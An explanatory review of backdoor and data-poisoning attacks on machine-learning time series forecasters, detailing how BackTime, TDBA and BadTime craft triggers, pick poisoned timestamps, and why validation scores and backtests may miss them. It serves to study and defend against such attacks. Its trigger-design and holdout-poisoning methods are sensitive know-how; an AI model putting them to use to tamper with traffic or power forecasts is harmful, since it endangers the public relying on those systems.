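# Data poisoning and distribution shift in time series forecasting: whether validation, monitoring and provenance checks would detect a backdoor in historical data

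## How does a forecasting model learn, and what does poisoning change?

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, retailers to forecast sales, and road authorities to forecast traffic. Many of these forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which learn regularities such as rush hours and public holidays from the recorded history rather than from written rules. Someone who deliberately alters part of that history changes what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. A careful attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a learned response that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears in the model's inputs. Whether the usual checks on a forecasting system would reveal a backdoor depends a good deal on how these models learn.

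### From road sensors to training examples

California's highways are a convenient example because researchers test forecasting backdoors on their traffic data. The state's transport department, Caltrans, runs the Performance Measurement System (PeMS), which collects readings every 30 seconds from more than 39,000 detectors in the major metropolitan areas. The research datasets pool these readings into five-minute steps, 288 to a day. Each sensor's series is a channel (many papers say "variable"), and a record with many channels is a multivariate time series. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced backdoor attacks to multivariate forecasting and uses several PeMS datasets. One of them, PEMS03, covers 358 sensors over 26,208 steps, or 91 days.

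Training software cuts the 91-day record into windows, each made of a stretch of past values and the stretch that follows, which the model has to forecast. The number of future steps is the horizon. Lin and colleagues use 12 past steps and a horizon of 12, or one hour of each, for all 358 channels at once, so the model takes in 4,296 numbers and outputs 4,296. The window then slides forward by five minutes to make the next example, and the full record yields about 26,000 examples. Because the windows overlap, a single reading, such as the count at one sensor at 8:05 on a Tuesday, appears in 24 of them, 12 times as part of the past and 12 times as part of the future.

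Learning is repeated correction. The model is a function with a great many adjustable parameters. It turns the past part of a window into a forecast, the training program measures how far the forecast lies from what really followed, and then it nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The most common yardstick in this literature is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |forecast − actual|

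If the model forecasts 100, 110 and 120 vehicles and the detector counts 90, 115 and 120, the misses are 10, 5 and 0 and the MAE is 5. Some teams train on the mean squared error instead, which gives large misses more weight. On unaltered PEMS03 data, the three models that Lin and colleagues trained had average errors between 15.78 and 20.00 across every sensor and every hour of the day. Such an average barely changes when a model goes wrong only in rare situations.

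Teams split the record by date so they can test the model on data it did not learn from. With the 60/20/20 split that Lin and colleagues use, roughly the first 55 days of PEMS03 are the training period, the next 18 are the validation period, used to compare models and settings, and the last 18 are the test period, used for the final score. A random split would put near-copies of the same window in both the training and test data, so memorization would inflate the score. Some researchers hold out sensors as well as dates, as Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, to see whether a model forecasts well for places it has no history for.

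Once the model is in service, its operators commonly add new readings to the historical data and retrain it on the longer record, so live inputs later become training data.

### Tampering with the feed, tampering with the history

An attacker can leave the historical data alone and alter the inputs to a trained model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), whose taxonomy of attacks on machine learning supplies much of the standard vocabulary, calls this evasion. The model has learned from clean data, but the attacker exploits its sensitivity to small, well-chosen changes. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked only when the model was confident and the expected error was largest. They raised the forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. Forecasters built on large language models have the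 same weakness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, found that small crafted changes did much more damage than random noise on systems that included TimeGPT and a forecaster running on GPT-4. An audit of the training data would not detect either attack, because neither alters that data.

Poisoning targets the training stage. In its cruder form, called availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model inaccurate overall, for instance by scrambling so much of the traffic archive that forecasts go wrong at every sensor. NIST considers this usually detectable because it worsens the standard performance metrics. NIST is mainly discussing classifiers, but the same reasoning largely applies to forecasting, provided the team has an unaltered stretch of data on which to measure the error.

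A backdoored model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The first recorded backdoor, BadNets (2017), targeted image classifiers. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class they had chosen. In forecasting, the trigger (the input pattern that activates the backdoor) is a short run of readings, and the target pattern is the curve of future values that the attacker wants the model to predict in response. For example, a model might forecast a jam at a junction in the next half hour whenever three nearby sensors show a certain slight wobble over twenty minutes. On days without the wobble, it would forecast as well as any other model. Lin and colleagues point out that several countries already use traffic forecasts to time their traffic lights, so a false forecast of a jam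 could cause an actual jam.

The attacker therefore has two goals, which Lin and colleagues describe in nearly the same terms as *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending forecasting models. The poisoned model should forecast accurately on clean inputs. When an input contains the trigger, the model's forecasts for the chosen channels should follow the target pattern, and Nguyen and colleagues add that its forecasts for the other channels should not change. Clean error measures the first goal and is the MAE on inputs without a trigger. Triggered error measures the second and is the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the attacker's target pattern when the trigger is present, so a *low* triggered error means that the attack works. A generally inaccurate model has a high clean error, and its bad forecasts are not evidence of a backdoor.

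NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to insert the trigger and the false values that follow it into the historical data, and later insert the trigger into the live feed. But if a team retrains on its own incoming data, a compromised sensor may be enough for both.

### Why a forecaster is not a classifier

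Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, and much of it makes assumptions that do not hold for time series. In an image collection, the pictures and their labels are separate and often come from different people. NIST therefore has a category, clean-label poisoning, for attackers who can alter the examples but not the labels. This distinction mostly disappears in forecasting, where the "label" of a window is the next hour of the same series, so anyone who can rewrite the series can rewrite both inputs and labels. BackTime, an attack built by Lin and colleagues, writes a trigger into the record and the target pattern immediately after it. An attacker could not alter only the inputs, because the same readings are the labels for earlier windows.

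This arrangement also constrains the attacker. An image can be mislabeled by changing one word in a file, but a false answer in a traffic archive is half an hour of readings, so the target pattern must look like real traffic, as must the trigger. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has to construct the trigger from the data up to that moment, because the rest of the series does not exist yet.

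Overlapping windows make it hard for a defender to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Some windows contain the whole trigger and the whole target pattern, but many more contain only a fragment of one or the other, so Lin and colleagues treat poisoning as a matter of degree. A forecaster's output is also harder to search for signs of a backdoor because it can be any curve, whereas a defender can check a classifier's fixed list of classes one at a time for one that is suspiciously easy to make the model predict.

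A person looking through training photographs has a fair chance of noticing an odd sticker or a dog labelled "cat", but can't easily tell from a plot of five-minute vehicle counts whether a dip at 14:20 really happened. Lin and colleagues argue that human judgement is unreliable here, so they use anomaly-detection software to measure how hard an alteration is to detect. They base this argument on the nature of the data, not on a trial with human reviewers, and a traffic engineer would surely notice rush-hour volumes at three in the morning. But genuine archives also contain many strange stretches. Berthelier and colleagues found long runs of zeros standing in for missing values, each followed by a sudden jump back to normal, and deleted those windows because no model could have predicted the jump. A stretch that looks wrong is therefore weak evidence of tampering, because faulty meters produce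 so many of them.

### Series that change on their own

Traffic also changes when every detector works and nobody tampers with the data. Distribution shift is the general name for a change over time in the statistics of the data or in the relation between past and future. If X is the past part of a window and Y is the future part, the change can be in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), or in the distribution of futures that follow a given past, P(Y | X). *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks perform as data ages, uses the common names covariate shift for a change in P(X) alone and concept drift for a change in P(Y | X).

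*Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model* (2024) gives an example of a change in the inputs. Its daily taxi counts drop sharply in some districts around 2020, probably because of COVID-19. A model trained only on pre-2020 data would suddenly receive inputs far below any in its training data, even if traffic in one hour still led to traffic in the next as before. The relation between inputs and outcomes could change if a bypass opened. A steep climb in traffic between seven and eight that used to end in a jam at half past eight would now clear without one, so the same inputs would call for a different forecast. Berthelier and colleagues show a real instance of such a mismatch in a single electricity customer, whose consumption took different courses after similar stretches of history.

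Definitions of "concept drift" vary. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) limits the term to changes in how outside factors correlate with the series of interest, so a single series by itself cannot have it. The wider definition is more useful for backdoors because the trigger and target pattern can both be in a single channel. A backdoor is in effect a small forged change in P(Y | X), where a few windows show a certain past followed by a future that never happened.

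Many forecasters routinely correct for part of the problem by rescaling each window by its own mean and spread before the model processes it, then undoing the rescaling afterwards. Berthelier and colleagues tested this on electricity data from the same customers at later dates, using 168 past steps to predict the next 24. Mean squared error fell from 20.56 with one fixed scale for all the data to 4.91 with the best variant of per-window rescaling. On traffic data with new dates and new sensors, where levels had shifted less, rescaling raised the error slightly, from 6.51 to 7.27. Rescaling also does not correct for a change in the relation between past and future values.

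Researchers disagree somewhat about how often a forecasting model needs retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten kinds of model on more than 43,000 retail sales series and found that occasional retraining kept accuracy about as high as continuous retraining did. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), reports that forecasts also stay as stable from one update to the next when models are retrained less often, in some cases not at all. *EvoST* (2026) examines a longer period, testing PeMS traffic forecasters five to fifteen years after training, on road networks that have since gained and lost sensors. The old models performed worse than up-to-date ones, but using recent data to update only the part that represents individual sensors closed 86% of the gap for a five-year-old model. A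 team can therefore probably update its model less often and less thoroughly than is usual, but over a period of years the model will still need new data.

Each such update gives an attacker a chance to poison the model. NIST gives the example of intrusion detection software in industrial plants. Operators retrain it on new operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during the retraining period can train the software to ignore the real attack later.

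Distribution shift can also hide an attack. If the counts near one junction start behaving oddly, the cause may be roadworks, a new warehouse, a recalibrated detector or someone falsifying the data, and the counts alone may not be enough to tell which. The learning process doesn't distinguish between these causes either. When a stadium fills at six and empties at ten, a small rise in traffic precedes a large one four hours later, and a good forecasting model should learn that pattern even though it is rare. A backdoor's trigger and target pattern have the same form. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Their method for finding and removing poisoned examples therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

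## How can a few altered timestamps teach a model a hidden response?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to insert a false pattern into the historical data often enough for the model to learn it, using changes small enough to pass for ordinary readings. Lin and colleagues presented one such attack, BackTime, at NeurIPS 2024. Later papers borrow from its design and compare their own attacks with it.

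### What BackTime writes into the record

The attacker has the training data and picks some channels and some moments in time. At each chosen moment t, BackTime overwrites the four readings before t with a trigger and the seven readings from t onwards with the target pattern, in all the chosen channels at once. If x is a channel's last untouched reading before the trigger, g the trigger and p the target pattern, then

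readings t−4 to t−1 become x + g₁, …, x + g₄

readings t to t+6 become x + p₁, …, x + p₇

Both stretches build on x because, on a live feed, it is the latest reading that the attacker has.

Size limits keep the edits inconspicuous. In the experiments, a trigger value could differ from the last untouched value by at most 0.2 standard deviations of the training data, and a target value by at most 0.4. If the standard deviation is 100 vehicles and the last untouched count is 200, the four trigger readings lie between 180 and 220, and the seven target readings between 160 and 240. The main target pattern that Lin and colleagues tested was the "cone", in which the counts rise and then fall back to where they started.

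These limits restrict how far the edited values can be from x, not from the real traffic counts. If real traffic climbed from 200 to 350 vehicles during those 55 minutes, the edit erases a rise of 150 and still stays within bounds. The limits also mean that, in this form, BackTime can make a model forecast a modest hump where traffic was about to surge, but not a collapse from heavy traffic to a standstill. However, nothing in the method enforces the cap on the target pattern. Lin and colleagues expect the attacker to respect it when drawing the curve.

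### One injection, 34 windows

The models in these experiments train on windows of 24 steps, 12 past and 12 future. One injection alters 11 consecutive steps. Because a new window starts at every step, 24 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows contain at least one altered reading. What the model learns from each window depends on where the altered readings fall relative to the split between past and future.

| Where the window's future begins | Windows | Altered readings in the past | Altered readings in the future |
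|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 15 steps before the target pattern | 12 | none | some or all of the trigger and pattern |
| 1 to 3 steps before it | 3 | part of the trigger | rest of the trigger, whole pattern |
| exactly where it starts | 1 | whole trigger | whole pattern |
| 1 to 6 steps after its start | 6 | whole trigger, beginning of the pattern | rest of the pattern |
| 7 to 18 steps after its start | 12 | some or all of the trigger and pattern | none |

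The model learns the hidden response mainly from the seven windows that have the whole trigger in the past and at least some of the target pattern in the future. Only one of the seven has the entire pattern. The same curve follows the trigger whatever the traffic was doing that day, so a model that responds to the trigger makes smaller errors on all seven. The 15 windows that begin earlier have false readings in the future but no complete trigger in the past to predict them, so they probably act much like noise. The last 12 windows have altered readings in the past and real traffic in the future, so the model learns from them, if anything, that the effect wears off.

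Lin and colleagues build this gradation into the attack with a weight for each window:

β = η(share of the target pattern in the future) × (1 if the past holds the whole trigger, otherwise 0)

They set η(x) = x, so the seven useful windows get weights of 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 1/7, and the other 27 get a weight of 0. (They describe η as a decreasing function, but their end values, η(0) = 0 and η(1) = 1, fit only an increasing one.) These weights affect only the attacker's calculations, and the victim's software trains on all 34 windows equally.

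### How the attacker finds a trigger

A useful trigger is one that a model will respond to after training on the poisoned record, so the attacker has to anticipate a training run that somebody else will carry out. Lin and colleagues express this as one optimization problem inside another:

choose g to minimize E[ L_attack( f(past; θ*), future ) · β ]

where θ* minimizes E[ L_forecast( f(past; θ), future ) ]

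with every |g| ≤ 0.2 sd and every |p| ≤ 0.4 sd

Here f is the forecasting model, θ denotes its adjustable parameters, and E is an average over windows cut from the *poisoned* record. The inner problem, which finds θ*, is the victim's ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the trigger that brings the trained model's forecasts closest to the target pattern.

Finding the exact best trigger would require training a new model for every candidate. BackTime instead uses a surrogate, a forecasting model that stands in for the victim's. The attacker first trains the surrogate on clean data, then alternates between updating it on the current poisoned record and adjusting the trigger to move its forecasts towards the target pattern. The surrogate was always FEDformer, a neural network for forecasting. The backdoor worked on victim models that used FEDformer and two other designs,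 TimesNet and Autoformer, so keeping a model's design secret is weak protection against this attack.

A small neural network generates each four-number trigger from the six readings before it and from a map of which channels tend to move together. The trigger's shape therefore varies, and a defender can't find it by searching the archive for a repeated string. Lin and colleagues report that the generator kept producing larger triggers, possibly because forecasting models learn large deviations more readily, so they had to add a hard cap on its output. They also push the trigger values to sum to roughly zero, which makes them alternate up and down like ordinary sensor noise. If their explanation is right, tighter size limits make a trigger harder to notice but also harder for the model to learn.

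### Moments that a clean model forecasts badly

BackTime poisons the timestamps where a clean model's forecast error is highest, because Lin and colleagues found that poisoning was most effective there. They trained a clean model on PEMS03 and sorted the timestamps into ten equal groups by the model's forecast error. For each group, they poisoned every timestamp and every channel with the same trigger (0.05 down and 0.05 up, repeated once), followed by the cone. They then trained a new model on each of the ten poisoned records and measured how much closer its forecasts came to the poisoned future than the clean model's did. The higher the clean model's error in a group, the larger this difference was.

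A plausible reason is that the ordinary inputs are poor predictors of the future at such moments, so they compete less with the trigger. Scale could also explain part of the effect, because errors in vehicle counts tend to be larger on busy roads at busy hours, and the comparison used absolute errors, which can drop further when they start high. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment on only one dataset. Still, the choice of timestamps matters to anyone inspecting an archive, because BackTime's edits fall mostly in stretches where a model trained on clean data also forecasts badly and where an analyst already expects odd data.

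### How well the attack works

The main experiments use three datasets of PeMS traffic counts, one of weather measurements, and ETTm1, which records the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers. The attack poisons 3% of timestamps (the temporal injection rate) and 30% of channels (the spatial injection rate). Lin and colleagues ran each experiment three times and compared BackTime with cruder attacks. The simplest draws one random trigger within the same size limit and reuses it at random times. The triggered errors below are averages over the three victim models, with the cone as the target pattern. For the clean models, which have no backdoor, the figure is the distance between their normal forecasts and the cone.

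| Dataset | Channels | Clean model | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 21 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

BackTime brings the forecasts 44% to 84% closer to the attacker's curve. On PEMS03, its triggered error of 17.52 is slightly below the same models' error of 18.23 on ordinary traffic, so they match the false curve about as closely as they predict real traffic. The attack also works with other shapes. With TimesNet as the victim on PEMS03, the triggered error was 20.83 for the cone, 21.96 for a rising curve and 20.96 for one that rises and then falls.

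The random trigger achieved between 75% and 90% of BackTime's reduction on four of the five datasets, but only 31% on PEMS08. For some combinations of dataset and model, it did about as well as BackTime or better. On PEMS04, the two attacks scored 27.08 and 26.94 with Autoformer, and the random trigger scored 16.67 with FEDformer, better than BackTime's 25.92. Lin and colleagues state that BackTime beats every other attack on PEMS04 with every model, but their full results contradict this. Another attack, which derives its trigger by running a forecasting model backwards from the target pattern, had the same average score as BackTime on that dataset, 26.17.

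One possible explanation is the way the trigger is injected. Whatever the trigger's shape, the attack replaces four varying readings with a nearly flat run, then starts the target pattern from the same level. A model may be able to learn that flatness as a cue, even without a carefully designed shape. Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of flatness separately from that of shape. In any case, an attacker does not need graph networks or nested optimization to plant a working backdoor, so a defender should not count on the attack being hard to build.

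Lin and colleagues expect that the model might not respond if gaps in the live sensor data leave the trigger incomplete, and they list triggers that survive missing values as an open problem. Under their threat model, the attacker also needs live access to every targeted channel to insert the trigger. At a spatial rate of 0.3, that means about 107 road sensors on PEMS03 and two channels on ETTm1.

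### What "3% of timestamps" means

An injection rate of 0.03 is the share of timestamps the attacker chooses, not the share of readings that change, so it doesn't mean that 97% of the record is untouched. BackTime's algorithm ranks all timestamps by clean error, selects the top 3%, and gives each one a four-step trigger and a seven-step target pattern. The appendix counts the same way, describing an injection at every timestamp in a group containing one-tenth of them as poisoning 10% of timestamps. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which copies BackTime's settings for a later attack, also calls the 3% "poisoned injection points".

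The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 steps, so 3% is roughly 470 positions. Each injection covers 11 steps, so if none overlap, the attacker rewrites about 5,200 steps, or a third of the readings in each poisoned channel. That is close to nine 55-minute injections a day, or nearly eight hours of every day, for 55 days at 107 sensors. Across all 358 channels, the attacker changes about 10% of the values. About 3,300 training windows, 21% of the total, would contain the whole trigger followed by some of the target pattern.

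A third is an upper limit because injections can overlap, and Lin and colleagues do not state whether BackTime keeps its positions apart. Neighbouring timestamps share most of their future readings, so those with a high clean error probably come in runs. If all 470 positions were consecutive, the injections would alter only about 3% of the steps, but each would overwrite most of the one before, leaving the model few complete triggers to learn from. The share altered in the main experiments is therefore between about 3% and 33%. The experiment with the ten groups must have had some overlap, because 11 steps at each of 10% of timestamps would otherwise fill 110% of the record.

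This weakens the claim that the attack is sparse. Lin and colleagues use "sparse" mainly to mean that the attack affects a subset of channels, which is accurate. But they also describe BackTime as injecting "a few stealthy triggers", which is a poor description of several hundred injections across 107 sensors. They report that the attack still works at half the temporal rate, which lowers the upper limit to about a sixth of the readings in a poisoned channel. An attacker on this scale needs bulk write access to the archive or control of the feed for weeks. Corrupting a handful of readings at one junction is a different threat that is largely unmeasured so far.

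### Patterns that arrive later

BackTime's target pattern begins immediately after the trigger and in all targeted channels at once. Liu and colleagues developed TDBA (temporally decoupled backdoor attack), in which a trigger can make the false pattern begin several steps into the forecast, with a different delay in each channel. In their example, an attacker acts at 18:00 and wants the forecast to show false congestion on the detour routes at 18:30, on the main highway at 19:00, and around metro stations at 20:30.

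The trigger has to encode when the target pattern should begin. For each channel, the attacker gives the trigger generator a small bell-shaped curve centred on that step. The generator learns to produce slightly different triggers for different delays, and the victim model learns to tell them apart. One version of the generator adapts BackTime's. Another runs a forecasting model in reverse, taking the desired future as input and producing a past to precede it. Without the timing signal, the triggered error on PEMS03 with Autoformer rose from 16.94 to 30.64 for the adapted generator and from 18.25 to 35.34 for the reverse one.

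The experiments test much shorter delays than the one in the scenario. TDBA also uses a 12-step horizon and a seven-step target pattern, so the pattern can begin at only six positions. On five-minute traffic data, the longest possible delay is 25 minutes. The scenario's curve begins two and a half hours ahead, beyond the one-hour horizon.

On the weather data, the reverse generator had a much lower triggered error than BackTime, at 3.48 against 23.22. On PEMS03, the adapted generator scored 17.21 and BackTime 22.04, but a simple attack that copies its triggers from real stretches of traffic scored 18.61, better than the 19.72 of TDBA's reverse generator. The comparison also favours TDBA because Liu and colleagues trained each BackTime model for one fixed delay, then tested it on random delays that differed by channel, which BackTime was not designed to handle. The paper's method selects timestamps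 with high forecasting error, but its experimental protocol selects them at random. The adapted generator's errors on clean inputs and on unaffected positions are also identical to two decimals for PEMS03 and PEMS08, which looks like a copying error.

TDBA also spreads its edits more widely, drawing a new random 30% of channels for each injection, so every channel contains some poison. If the injections didn't overlap, about a tenth of each channel's readings would change, compared with a third of the readings in BackTime's fixed set of channels. An auditor who samples a few channels is more likely to include a poisoned one under TDBA, but will find fewer altered readings in it.

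### Longer horizons, at the price of more access

Twelve steps is a short horizon for electricity planners, who may want forecasts for weeks ahead. A brief trigger tends to lose its influence over horizons that long. The attack in *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches horizons of 720 steps, which is 30 days of hourly data. Its target pattern fills the first 55% of the forecast.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim uploads data, model design and settings to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. The attacker cannot change the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect, but can change the training examples and the training objective. BadTime alters individual windows as the training software loads them and leaves the stored series unchanged. Overlapping windows therefore do not constrain the attack, because a reading can be false in one training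 example and true in the next. The archive also stays clean, so comparing it with the original sensor logs will not reveal the attack.

An attacker who controls training can also increase the backdoor's influence on the model. In ordinary training, a few poisoned windows have little effect on the average error, and the false part of each window has even less. BadTime calculates the error on the target pattern separately and gives it its own weight, so the backdoor no longer depends on how often it appears in the data. By default, the attack poisons 10% of training windows, and Xiang and colleagues report that it remains effective at 1%. These are percentages of windows, so they are not comparable with BackTime's 3%.

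The attacker poisons some windows whose real future already resembles the target pattern and others whose real future differs from it as much as possible. If the attacker used only the first kind, the model could learn to predict the pattern from the ordinary inputs that normally precede it. Including the second kind leaves the trigger as the only feature that all the poisoned windows share, so the model learns to predict the pattern when the trigger appears, even if the rest of the input points to a different future.

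BadTime's trigger is also harder to connect with its effect. Xiang and colleagues split it into fragments and place them in the channels that most influence the target, at the delay where the statistical link is strongest. A false forecast for one meter could therefore come partly from another meter's readings hours earlier. In the main experiments, the attack targeted one channel and altered 14 time steps in each of two channels, usually including the target. To use the backdoor, an attacker would need to tamper with two sensors or spoof their readings, which is much easier than doing so for a hundred.

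Xiang and colleagues tested six model designs on seven datasets. Averaged over all 42 combinations, the triggered error was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. Clean models, which had never encountered a trigger, averaged about 0.72, so BackTime barely steers forecasts of this length. At 720 steps, on an hourly transformer dataset with TimesNet, the figures were 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model. The clean model's error on ordinary inputs at that length is 0.493, so the forecasts with the trigger are about as close to the attacker's version of the future as honest forecasts are to the real one. (The scoring covers the whole forecast for the target channel, including the last 45%, where the correct answer is still the real series.)

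It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from a better trigger, because BadTime's attacker can modify the training objective as well as the data. When Xiang and colleagues removed individual parts of the method, one of which was the modified objective, the triggered error rose by 31% to 89%. They also adjusted BadTime separately for each combination of dataset and model. They describe BackTime as poisoning the windows whose forecasts lie closest to the target pattern, whereas Lin and colleagues' original attack selects those with the highest clean error. If Xiang and colleagues reimplemented BackTime as they describe it, their baseline differs somewhat from the original.

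| | BackTime | TDBA | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before deployment | write access to the training data | write access to the training data | control of the training run |
| Knowledge of the victim's model | none; uses a surrogate | none; uses a surrogate | full |
| Channels carrying the trigger | 30%, a fixed set | 30%, redrawn for each injection | two |
| Longest horizon tested | 12 steps | 12 steps | 720 steps |
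| Start of the target pattern | first forecast step | any of six steps, by channel | first forecast step |
| What the poisoning rate counts | injection positions (3%) | injection positions (3%) | training windows (10%, at lowest 1%) |
| Triggered error | PEMS03: 17.52 (clean model 35.62) | PEMS03: 17.21 (BackTime 22.04) | average of 42 settings: 0.288 (BackTime 0.673) |

BackTime and TDBA are the relevant threats for a team that trains its own models on data from elsewhere, but the evidence for them only covers forecasts up to 12 steps ahead. The long-horizon results apply to teams that outsource training.

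### Newer targets

In all three attacks, success is measured by how closely a forecast follows a curve. A power company would care more about what its operators or control software then do. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors aimed at the forecasts that guide the operation of power distribution networks, and tries to connect the false forecast to disruption of the network. A false forecast with a small average error could still cause damage if it arrives at the evening peak, so triggered error alone may be a poor guide to the harm done.

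Other ideas come from time series classification, where researchers have studied backdoors for longer. Xiang and colleagues describe FreqBack, an attack that measures which frequencies a model is most sensitive to and builds its trigger there. A frequency is how fast a fluctuation repeats, so in traffic data the daily cycle has a low frequency and jitter from one reading to the next has a high one. Such a trigger can be spread thinly over a long stretch of data instead of being confined to four consecutive readings.

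A backdoor could also arrive in a pretrained model. Many teams now start from a model that someone else has trained on a large collection of series and adapt it to their own data. BackTransfer showed that backdoors planted in a pretrained classifier can carry over to the tasks it is later adapted to. Of the ten time series attacks that Xiang and colleagues compare, seven target classification and three target forecasting (BackTime, TDBA and BadTime). None of those three plants its backdoor in a pretrained forecaster for others to adapt. *Mind the Intention* also leaves out forecasters built on large language models, in part because planting a controllable trigger and target pattern seems more practical in the Transformer models it focuses on. A team that downloads a pretrained forecaster is still in much the same position as BadTime's victim, because a backdoor could have been planted during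 training on someone else's computers even if the team's own archive is clean.

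## Would a standard validation score or backtest reveal it?

Because a backdoor changes a model's forecasts only when the trigger is in the input, its effect on the validation score depends on how often the trigger occurs in the validation period:

validation error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary windows + q × error on windows with the trigger

Here q is the share of validation windows that contain the trigger. If the attacker altered only the training period, q is practically zero and the score equals the clean error, which the attacker is trying to preserve. A few triggered windows would hardly change the score. The 18-day validation period of PEMS03 has about 5,200 windows, so an extra error of 20 vehicles at 30% of the sensors in one forecast adds about 0.001 to an average error of roughly 18.

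This argument assumes that the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary forecasts, which isn't guaranteed. A poisoned model might respond to real traffic that resembles the trigger, and hundreds of false readings could make its forecasts less accurate overall.

### What the attacks did to ordinary accuracy

Lin and colleagues measured the clean error of every model they attacked. The figures below are averages over their three model designs.

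| Dataset | Clean model | Random trigger | BackTime | Change with BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.05 | 18.23 | +6% |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 21.50 | 22.60 | −7% |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.81 | 19.67 | +2% |
| Weather | 12.75 | 14.53 | 8.43 | −34% |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.14 | −9% |

On three of the five datasets, the backdoored models forecast ordinary data better than the clean ones did. The drop in error on PEMS04 is probably an accident. The clean FEDformer model had an error of 28.83, while its four attacked versions had errors between 17.95 and 21.51, so there seems to be a mistake in the clean run or in the table. Without FEDformer, the backdoored models' error on PEMS04 is about 5% higher than the clean models'.

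The 34% fall in average error on Weather is also hard to attribute to the poison, because the other three attacks tested on this dataset all raised the error. Perhaps the BackTime models were trained or scored under slightly different conditions, but Lin and colleagues don't explain it. The traffic results are more believable. TimesNet's error rose by 6% to 7% on all three traffic datasets, so the attack probably does make that design slightly less accurate.

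An attacker who controls the training run can directly limit how much the backdoor reduces ordinary accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues tuned BadTime, they checked the model's validation forecasts during training and adjusted the attack to balance its strength against ordinary accuracy. Across their 42 combinations of dataset and model, the error on clean data rose by an average of only 0.7%. Individual results ranged from a 16% rise for one model on electricity data to a 22% fall for another on transformer data. The main experiments used a single random seed, so some of this variation is chance.

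Xiang and colleagues also applied three defences to BadTime, and these removed between 12% and 98% of the backdoor. In every case, the defended model's error on clean data stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's, and they conclude that a victim can't use ordinary accuracy to judge whether the backdoor is gone. The tolerance is loose, since 0.05 is a fifth of the clean model's error on the weather data, but the conclusion fits the other results.

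### Would anyone notice a 6% rise?

A team that trains on a poisoned PEMS03 archive gets an error of 18.23. It has no clean copy, so it never learns that the error would have been 17.27 without the poisoning.

A backdoored model's score doesn't look wrong by itself either. On clean data, the three designs' scores range from 15.78 to 20.00, a much wider gap than the attack causes. A backdoored FEDformer, at 16.34, easily beats a clean TimesNet, so a team choosing between those two by validation score would deploy the backdoored one.

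Random variation between training runs is another problem. Lin and colleagues do not report it, but their results for three shapes of target pattern suggest how large it is. They list a clean TimesNet model beside each shape, with errors of 20.00, 20.11 and 19.50. A clean model never trains on a target pattern, so these appear to be three repeats of the same experiment. They differ by up to 3%, even though each is an average over three runs. BackTime raised the error by 6%, 4% and 3% in the same comparison.

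Legitimate changes to the training method can raise clean error by more than 6%. The defensive training method that Nguyen and colleagues propose raises it by up to 10% in their tests on additional model designs. To attribute a 6% rise to poisoning, a team would need several models of the same design, trained the same way on a trusted version of the same history, but a team with that much trusted history would do better to train its forecasting model on it.

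### If the attacker reaches the validation period

The simplest procedure, a single chronological holdout, relies on the later part of the record being sound. But the validation data come from the same sensors as the training data and usually sit in the same database, so an attacker with bulk write access to the training data probably has it to the validation data too.

If the attacker writes triggers and target patterns into both the training and evaluation data, the recorded values in the altered stretches are the target pattern. The evaluation software compares each forecast with those recorded values, so a backdoored model scores better on these stretches than a clean model that forecasts the real traffic.

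The published PEMS03 averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. On ordinary windows, the clean models are better by 0.96 vehicles. On target patterns, the backdoored models are better by about 18.10, because their forecasts miss the pattern by 17.52 on average and the clean models' forecasts by 35.62. Let p be the share of scored values that belong to a target pattern whose whole trigger is in the input. Then

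clean model's lead = (1 − p) × 0.96 − p × 18.10

and the lead disappears when p reaches about 5%.

At BackTime's usual rate, each injection contributes 28 such values per channel: seven from the window whose future starts with the pattern, six from the next, and so on down to one. If injections at 3% of timestamps don't overlap, these make up 7% of the scored values in a poisoned channel and 2% across all 358 channels. The clean model's lead in the overall average would shrink from 0.96 to about 0.56, and the backdoored model would lead by nearly 0.4 in the poisoned channels alone.

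This estimate assumes the published averages hold evenly across windows and channels, and any overlap between injections would lower p. Lin and colleagues did not test this by poisoning a validation period, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Poisoned data in the holdout hides part of the accuracy lost to the backdoor, and with enough of it, a team that picks models by validation score will pick the one that learned the backdoor best.

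### Backtests, cross-validation and retraining

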